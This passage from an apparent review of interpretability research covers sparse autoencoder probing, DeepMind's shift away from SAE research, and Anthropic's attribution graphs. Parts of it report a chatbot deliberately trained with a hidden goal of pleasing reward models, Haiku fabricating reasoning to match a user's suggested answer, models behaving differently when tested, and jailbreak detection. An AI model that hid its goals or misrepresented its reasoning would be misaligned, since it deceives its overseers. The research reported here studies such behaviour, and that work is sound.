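With so many methods and datasets, autoencoder probes would score best on some datasets by luck. The group therefore imitated a researcher who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. It picked whichever method did best on validation data and recorded that method's score on separate test data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and an autoencoder probe scores 0.91, so the researcher picks the autoencoder probe.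 If logistic regression then scores 0.90 on the test data and the autoencoder probe scores 0.88, adding the autoencoder probe to the options has lowered the researcher's test score by 0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The group had expected as much, and moved on to harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
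|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Shifted data | Test prompts altered or translated, on eight tasks | Autoencoder probes often worse |

In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the group compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

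One of the eight shifted tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. They tried 15 other languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that its response depended on the language.

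Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in October 2024. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes at the last token of a prompt, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share rose to 19.6%.

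But the baseline still saw only one token. Anthropic had given its baseline the highest value of each coordinate of the activations, which makes little sense for a residual stream whose coordinates have no special status. The group built a fairer rival, which gives each token's activation x_t a learned weight and averages the probe's results:

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t·v), where a = softmax(x_t·q)

This works much like a single attention head, in which q selects the relevant tokens and v measures the concept. Adding it to the baselines reduced the autoencoders' share of wins to 8.7%.

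Logistic regression could also find faults in datasets that sparse autoencoders had revealed. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset really were ungrammatical. Logistic regression could identify such sentences too. Another latent exposed a flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from AI writing, in which the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers made the same discovery by running logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The autoencoder was more convenient, because descriptions of its latents were already on Neuronpedia. It could also separate several causes, whereas an ordinary probe gives only one direction.

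Probing performance rose slightly across eight autoencoder designs from the previous two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. This casts doubt on how much the competition to lower reconstruction error had achieved. The group also qualified its results, noting that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

### Harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile run its own test, which it described in a forum post in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. The team wanted a task that other people cared about, with an objective measure of success, on which autoencoders might do better than other methods.

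The Google DeepMind team chose to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt from the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

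The team also tested on data unlike the training data, because a probe that only recognises the style of HarmBench would be of little use. This out-of-distribution set combined other collections of harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and internal chat data. The team added jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, and reserved some for this set. It also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the out-of-distribution set 3,850.

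The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

Autoencoder probes did worse, although the post is inconsistent about how much worse. According to its summary, single latents couldn't fit even the training set, and a probe needed about 20. In the results section, five or more latents closed most of the gap, and the best single latent came close to the linear probe in some cases. More importantly, according to both sections, probes with enough latents were near perfect on data like the training data but transferred less well to the new datasets and jailbreaks.

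The team suspected that its autoencoders were the problem. Those released for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. The two methods helped about equally, but according to the summary, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the autoencoders and the linear probe.

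The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, so that the probe was not restricted to a few latents. On the training data, this probe was within about 0.001 of the probe on the original activations. On the out-of-distribution set, it was 0.048 worse with the original autoencoders and 0.039 worse with the fine-tuned ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost some information relevant to harmful intent.

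### Why the team had expected the opposite

Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar data. They distinguish three things a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training examples, and training on enough data removes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data but fails when the kind of data changes. The true signal holds in both the original and the new data. Both kinds of probe were near perfect on the validation set, so noise wasn't the problem, and the difference between them on unfamiliar data had to come from how well each avoided spurious correlations.

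The team had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each would have its own latent or small group of latents. A sparse probe would then use only those latents, while an ordinary probe, with many more weights, might also fit subtle quirks of the training set.

In hindsight, the team saw several ways this might be wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't help. Or it may be, but the autoencoder learned the concepts badly or missed some of them. Spurious correlations may also have latents of their own, which a sparse probe can pick as easily as the true signal. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Training better autoencoders could fix only some of these problems, and the team couldn't tell from the experiment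 which ones were present.

The autoencoders had one success, again in finding faults in data. One of the best latents for separating the two training sets responded to question marks. The team then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. It also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before training any of the probes in the final comparison.

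This cleaning also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts otherwise. The final comparison therefore somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed. The team thought it could probably have found the faults in other ways with more time, and cited Kantamneni and colleagues in support.

### Latents that fire too often

The rest of the post mostly dealt with the hard-to-interpret latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so a penalty on it can't distinguish two latents that each fire on 30% of tokens from one that fires on 59% and another that fires on 1%. The team added a term that grows with the square of each firing rate p_i:

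penalty = Σ_i p_i + Σ_i p_i² / s

The constant s sets the firing rate above which the second term dominates. With s at 0.1, the total penalty is 2.4 for the two latents each firing 30% of the time and 4.1 for the pair firing 59% and 1% of the time. Autoencoders trained with this penalty had almost no latents that fired very often, and their reconstructions were only slightly worse.

The usual interpretability score barely reflected the change, because it averages over latents and gives one that rarely fires as much weight as one that fires constantly. Smith and colleagues described an extreme case in which a dictionary would get an excellent average score because most of its latents each detect one pair of words, even though a few thousand uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction of the activations. They recommended weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. By that measure,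 the new penalty either left interpretability unchanged or improved it. They weren't sure that removing frequent latents was right, since these might represent something real that nobody had understood, and they hadn't tested the new autoencoders on downstream tasks.

### The decision

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", by which it meant research on understanding and improving autoencoders. It would keep using them as one tool among others, and might return to the research if it found an especially promising direction or if others made progress on the main flaws. It no longer expected autoencoders to transform interpretability and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them, though it did not call them useless or tell other people to stop working on them. It was also pessimistic about related methods such as transcoders.

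Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but not enough to justify the change by themselves. They also cited the three studies on unlearning, steering and probing, and Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception. Their other reasons were known defects such as absorption and the shortage of successes in fair comparisons. The best success they knew of used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns in code), a task they considered rather contrived. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a convincing use for them.

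The team recommended that researchers who kept working on sparse autoencoders spend less effort on reducing reconstruction error at a given L0 and more on fixing the flaws that limit autoencoders in practice. It praised Matryoshka autoencoders as progress on absorption. The team's own plans included studying the differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. In December 2025, it published an essay on pragmatic interpretability that expanded on the view behind these choices, that researchers should show interpretability is useful on practical tasks.

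Only part of the evidence behind the decision came from outside the lab. Arthur Conmy, the senior author of the unlearning study, worked at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the March post. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who also worked there and co-wrote the post, were co-authors of the study of 113 datasets, Nanda as senior author. The junior researchers on both projects did the work as trainees in the MATS programme. Only the Stanford benchmark was largely independent, though Nanda gave advice on selecting latents. The lab was testing its own programme more than it was giving way to critics, and the negative results from the four studies are less independent of one another than they might seem.

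### What does a sparse probe test?

The post started an argument on X, which Sam Marks, lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, copied into the comments. Tom McGrath began it by saying he was attached to the goal of learning something new from a model without supervision, not to the details of the method. Nanda answered that people had wanted autoencoders not only to find unexpected concepts but also to represent them crisply and, ideally, break down the activations completely. He wrote that finding unexpected concepts remained promising and that the team had tested the other hopes.

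Marks disagreed that sparse probing tested sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents, he wouldn't necessarily expect a probe on a few of those latents to generalise better than an ordinary one. He argued that the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which might have been true but isn't a claim about autoencoders. He was grateful for the experiments but objected to presenting them as evidence of the autoencoders' limitations. He also complained of "bad judgement in selecting downstream applications", and thought researchers should pick tasks on which interpretability had a realistic chance of offering something other methods don't.

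A commenter on the post suggested that the model might represent "schmarmful intent", an invented concept that overlaps almost entirely with harmful intent as the datasets define it. A linear probe trained on the labels will find the best direction for the datasets' concept. An autoencoder may find the model's concept and score worse on the datasets, yet predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter proposed using that behaviour as the prediction target instead, such as whether the model would refuse after reading part of a prompt.

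Nanda replied to Marks that he had changed his mind because of several failed attempts at downstream tasks, the defects discovered by then, and how narrow the few successes were, not just this one experiment. He admitted that his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved, but he maintained that it counted for something. People want to detect harmful intent, and he would have been satisfied with an autoencoder that came close to the linear probe. He took a large gap to mean that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the autoencoder was bad.

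Marks is right that a perfect dictionary could do worse in this comparison, and Smith and colleagues had conceded in the post that they were no longer sure even an ideal autoencoder should do better. The result from the probe trained on reconstructions is harder to dismiss, though. That probe wasn't restricted to a few latents and still did worse on new data, so these autoencoders were losing relevant information, which a complete decomposition wouldn't do. Nanda's practical argument also doesn't depend on what an ideal autoencoder would do, because a lab deciding how to use its researchers' time can reasonably ask what the existing ones are good for.

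Marks also thought that much of the evidence should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. He didn't count using a linear probe as interpretability if researchers used it only as a classifier and never looked at the direction it found. In his view, a win for such a probe therefore showed that the task didn't need interpretability. He applied the same standard to his own work. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, his group had removed a gender bias from a classifier by switching off latents, but a later test showed that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought. He still considered it the right kind of task, because his group had used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones to remove, without any labelled examples of the unwanted concept.

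Conmy agreed with most of what Marks wrote. He had become more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole and was no longer doing much mechanistic work. He still thought autoencoders had achieved too little for the effort put into them, even counting the cross-layer transcoders Anthropic had just published.

### Choosing better latents

Several later papers argued that the Stanford benchmark had used the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, distinguishes latents that mainly respond to a concept in the input from latents that mainly make the model produce it. To measure the second role, the paper takes the tokens that score highest when a latent's direction is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and checks whether activating the latent makes the model write them. Latents that did well on this test were much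 better at steering than latents that only detected a concept, even when the detectors' descriptions fitted the concept. This explains why choosing the best detectors hadn't improved steering in the benchmark.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users label posts with tags such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, and required some evidence that the latent affects the output. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum. On Gemma 2 9B, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the Stanford benchmark for at least several of the forums, though prompting was still better. When they tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, they got poor results much like the original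 ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, and that seems right. It shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, which the automatic descriptions had obscured. But the Stanford team started from concepts and tested each method on all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen started from the dictionary and kept the latents that best matched a tag. They also compared their results with a LoRA score from a different and probably harder set of concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no good latent for it. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses part of the appeal of an unsupervised technique. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, of more interest to researchers than to companies running a product.

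*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best approach. Large dictionaries split a concept among several latents, so the paper recommends also considering latents whose directions are similar to a linear probe's.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a different defence, which accepts the negative results but limits their scope. It observes that in the tasks where autoencoders had lost, researchers already knew the concept they were looking for. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent, for example, can collect examples of it, and a supervised method will make better use of them. But an autoencoder can help researchers find concepts they haven't thought of and so can't collect examples of, such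 as an unexpected property of patients' records that predicts their health, or an irrelevant detail that biases a model's decisions. The question marks in Google DeepMind's training data were a discovery of this kind.

The two sides held similar views on this. Nanda had told Marks that most of the impressive applications of autoencoders were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He said he leaned towards thinking this could justify making them a central focus of the field, though he saw good arguments either way. One participant in the forum discussion compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often draw the boundaries in odd places.

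However, other methods can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues had found the same faults in datasets with ordinary probes, once they knew what to look for. Marks mentioned an auditing exercise in which searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative to autoencoders. He also attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He expected more from cases where researchers know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it, such as telling whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person wants to hear.

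## Anthropic's attribution graphs, 2025

Anthropic kept building on sparse decomposition. On 27 March 2025, within days of Google DeepMind's post, it published two long companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a way to diagram the steps a language model takes from a prompt to its next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, had all commented on an early version of *Circuit Tracing*, so they presumably knew what Anthropic had found when they expressed doubts about transcoders.

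### From autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at one point in a model but doesn't explain how the model computed them. Suppose a latent in layer 5 affects one in layer 9. Part of the effect passes through the MLP neurons in between, and because each neuron is nonlinear, the size of the effect depends on what else is active. Researchers who built circuits from autoencoder latents in 2024 had to estimate these effects from gradients.

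A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons. It has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. If transcoders replace all the MLP layers and the attention weights stay fixed, the input to each latent is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier ones. Nanda, whose team now doubted this approach, had helped to develop it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) traced circuits this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the core of their own procedure as essentially the same.

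Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_e^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_d^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ is the list of latents that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the prediction of what that layer's neurons would have written. A latent in layer 3 has one output direction for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on. Training minimises the squared errors summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

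λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_d,i‖ · a_i)

The tanh function levels off at one, so once a latent is strongly active, increasing its activation adds hardly any penalty. This should limit the shrinkage that the L1 penalty caused.

The cross-layer design makes the diagrams shorter by collapsing repeated steps, since models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to latents in layer 1. The average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The drawback is that the original model may actually work in steps. In the Copenhagen example, the longer diagram also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the shorter one omits.

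### Replacing the neurons

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Haiku. They then ran the research model with the transcoder's predictions in place of all its MLP outputs. Its most likely next token was the same as the original model's in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* quotes the 50% figure as a limit of the method, but it applies only to these harder tokens and to the research model. Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

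The replacement model goes wrong half the time, which makes it a poor guide to the original, so the researchers build a corrected copy, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They record the original model's attention weights and normalisation factors on that prompt and hold them fixed. At each layer and token, they also add an error term, the difference between the neurons' actual output and the transcoder's prediction.

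The copy then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. Even a useless transcoder would therefore give an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the latents explain anything.

### Drawing and pruning the graph

An attribution graph has a node for each active latent, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output token. The edge from a latent s to a later latent t is the amount that s adds to the input of t:

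edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

In the second line, d_s^ℓ is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J^ℓ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from where s writes at layer ℓ to where t reads. The sum runs from s's layer through the layer before t's.

Suppose a latent that makes the model say "Austin" has these inputs (the numbers are invented):

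| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.3 | 7.5% |

The edges add up to 4.0. If that is above the latent's threshold, 4.0 is also its activation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the team calculates how much each one influences the output along all possible paths. If "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output token "Austin", and Texas supplies another 10% directly, then Texas has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.4, by these two routes. With A as the matrix of all such shares, the influence along paths of every length is

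B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The shares use absolute values, so negative edges count too. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers read the texts that activate each latent, label it, and group latents that do the same job on a given prompt into what they call supernodes. In one prompt, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. The team tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in the papers therefore depend a good deal on human judgement.

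### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, and the word "capital" activates latents that make the model output a capital. The Texas and capital latents both feed the "say Austin" latents. In the shortcut, direct edges run from Dallas to Austin.

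This describes only the replacement model. To test whether it also holds for Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups, then changed the latents' contributions inside Haiku itself. When they set the Dallas latents to a negative multiple of their usual value, the Texas and "say Austin" latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" latents instead, "say a capital" weakened and Texas stayed about the same. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals.

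They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents stood for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this swap shouldn't have produced California's capital. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the Kobe Bryant example of 2024, in which Anthropic only listed the latents that mattered.

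Some of these checks are less independent of the graph than they appear. The researchers apply a change up to a chosen layer, hold the neurons' output fixed until that layer, and let the model run from there. Up to that layer, the direct effects have to agree with the graph because both come from the same fixed weights. The effects after that layer, especially on the model's answer, are the real tests. The researchers also had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero often changed too little, which suggests the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

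### What the graphs turned up

In a more surprising case, Haiku was given a first line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latent there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they switched on a latent for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found latents for a planned word in only about half the poems they looked at.

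When Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of latents estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. In another case, a user asked for help with a calculation too hard for the model and suggested an answer. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to invent a matching intermediate step, though its written reasoning gave no sign that it had done so.

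These are all successes that the researchers selected. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model did.

### Missing attention

The method can't explain attention weights because it copies them from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why an attention head picked out that word. Anthropic's 2021 account of induction heads had explained this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method could be seen as a step back here. For multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option but not how it recognised that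 option as correct.

As a remedy, the paper suggests breaking attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents. This is possible because a score multiplies the vector at one position by the vector at another, and each vector can be treated as a sum of latents' directions. With a hundred active latents at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head. Anthropic published a follow-up later in 2025, *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still lists fixed attention as a limitation of the original method.

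### Inherited faults

Transcoders share many of the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and latents became narrower as the dictionary grew. This is the feature splitting reported in 2023, and grouping latents by hand only works around it. Concepts without a latent end up in the error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. One prompt used scrambled letters to request password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused.

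The transcoder may also compute its output differently from the model. To test this, the team removed every latent in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good. But when they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and then diverged in later layers, especially in size. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test even though they reconstructed activations better, so reconstruction error was again an incomplete measure of quality.

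Outside studies found similar limits in other kinds of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested an image classifier. Accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for every part of the image. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders performed about equally well. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLP layers it studied in an image generator, without error terms. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine details such as textures, small objects and sharp edges.

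### A model with a hidden goal

Safety researchers hope to use such tools to detect a model's hidden goals. In March 2025, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a chatbot to have a hidden goal as a test case. Labs often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on texts about a fictional study, which claimed that reward models have odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. They then trained it to satisfy some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The chatbot also began to satisfy preferences it hadn't been trained to satisfy, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of pleasing reward models.

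They used the model for the auditing exercise that Marks mentioned in the forum discussion, where the task was to discover its goal. Sparse autoencoders looked like the best tool at first, but searching the training data proved a good alternative. Marks took this to show that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised, though an auditor needs access to the data to do so. Despite their doubts, Smith and colleagues counted this kind of investigation among the more promising uses of autoencoders.

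Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model's circuits. One latent represented the reward models' supposed preferences. It was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the subject, but for only one of the same 100 questions without the chat format. Suppressing the relevant latents cut the probability of one of the model's habits, adding a verse about the poem it had just written, from about 48% to 12%. The chocolate habit depended mostly on other latents, as if the model had learned it separately. These results show how the goal affected behaviour, but not that graphs could have revealed it, because the researchers knew the goal in advance. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

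### Use outside Anthropic

Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the main experiments, but Anthropic shared its graph interface and advice on training transcoders. It estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, and that a larger one for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. Many university groups could train the smaller one.

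Michael Hanna helped build the open-source library *circuit-tracer* as an Anthropic Fellow, and it let many users make attribution graphs without training anything. It takes an open model with ready-made transcoders, computes the graph for any prompt, displays it in the interface from Anthropic's papers, and lets the user change latents and see how the output responds. Neuronpedia also shows graphs for selected models. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, lead authors on Anthropic's two papers, also coauthored the library, so the lab influenced it directly.

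Other researchers then worked on the most laborious steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate grouping latents, and *ADAG* (2026) tries to automate describing them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses attribution to discard unimportant latents before anyone interprets them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Its funders include the German government, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, none of which is a frontier lab, although the library addresses a problem that came from Anthropic's work.

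Researchers also applied the method to new models and questions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained ordinary transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, returned to planning, looking for evidence that a model represents a word before writing it and that this representation affects what the model writes. It argued that such planning appears as models grow.

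### Tools for generating hypotheses

Smith and colleagues had also been pessimistic about transcoders. Conmy, commenting on the day Anthropic's papers came out, found them exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before they would help with safety. In the most sympathetic reply in the forum discussion, the participant who had compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms gave up the larger claim for them but told Marks that they could still suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour. This participant liked the new papers' pruning and tools, and their acknowledgement that people may have to adjust the results by hand. The participant added that it was still unclear whether other methods could generate equally good hypotheses without the large initial cost, or without access to a model's internals at all.

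Lindsey and colleagues defend their graphs on similar grounds. They call the graphs sources of hypotheses, which researchers must then test in the original model. In their view, thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and a simpler tool such as a linear probe may then be enough to check it. They report that a trained reader can find the key mechanism in a good graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. They also believe they found mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they didn't write down their guesses in advance or run a blind comparison.

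This is a reasonable defence, and the rhyming example supports it, but it leaves open whether the graphs find more than other methods would for the same effort. Lindsey and colleagues did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term approach and thought it quite likely that they would later share significantly different methods. By 2026, Anthropic's priorities had changed.

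## Where outside work went after DeepMind's decision, 2025–2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had done much to popularise sparse autoencoders, so its decision in March 2025 to deprioritise research on them is a useful test of whether labs set the agenda. If they do, many outside researchers should have soon switched from sparse autoencoders to the topics the team was moving to. But they could also have switched because they had read the same negative results as the team, or because newer AI models raised more interesting questions.

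### Who moved, and why

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase, and projects that the total could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. So the field grew quickly in the year one of its leading teams became more pessimistic about it. But the count doesn't show where outside work went after DeepMind's decision, because it covers every method and many of the 2025 papers must have been under way before March. The paper attributes the growth to the spread of large language models, which makes more people want to know why a model gave a particular answer. If so, the labs increased interest in the subject mainly by releasing models, regardless of what their interpretability teams chose to study.

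Researchers' own accounts of their choices are more informative. Daniel Tan had already announced a move from mechanistic to what he called prosaic interpretability, probably a few months before the March decision, so the decision can't explain his change of mind. He had a general sense that the ambitious version of the field wasn't working out. On his website he also gave personal reasons, mainly that work on fundamental methods felt too far from the conceptual questions he cared about.

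Others felt pressure to leave autoencoder research. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher writes that people now tell him autoencoders don't work and imply he should find another subject. He considers this an overcorrection. Those people may have got their view from DeepMind's post, the Stanford and MIT studies, or their own failed experiments.

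In the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda argued that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He had once thought it had a low chance of being extremely important, but now thought it had a high chance of being moderately important.

Yet his team didn't think it had redirected the field. In December 2025, nine months after the decision, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's new approach and called on others to join. The team's impression was that most researchers still preferred curiosity-driven basic science, although it found this hard to judge.

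The essay also gives reasons for changing course that applied to anyone studying the newest models. By 2025, models were showing behaviour that safety researchers had only speculated about, such as acting differently when they realised they were being tested. Many of the standard tools were also harder to use on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models pick each token partly at random, and gradients can't pass through those choices, so methods that use gradients to trace an answer back to its causes stop working after one token.

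Google DeepMind also credits people who made many of its points earlier, including Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt, Buck Shlegeris and Sam Marks. Casper's forum posts on the subject date from 2023, so in this case outside researchers also influenced the lab.

### Trainees and the new subjects

The lab's influence is much easier to see in the projects it supervised. The December essay describes several projects by trainees in the MATS programme that fit the plans the lab had announced in March, such as studying reasoning models and the differences between models.

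Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version from before the reasoning training. They first calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for every token in the reasoning model's answers. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 40% at the start of a sentence and the base model gives it 1%, the divergence is about 1.2, with all other tokens lumped together. If the probabilities are 90% and 88%, it is only about 0.002.

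The real differences were concentrated in a few places, mainly at the start of sentences where the model backtracks. When Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model continue from "Wait", it was reasonably good at correcting itself, so they suspected that it already had this skill but was bad at telling when to use it. To test this, they let the base model write the answers, used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, and made the base model backtrack at those points with a steering vector. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage, which is good evidence for their account because the base model still did most of the writing.

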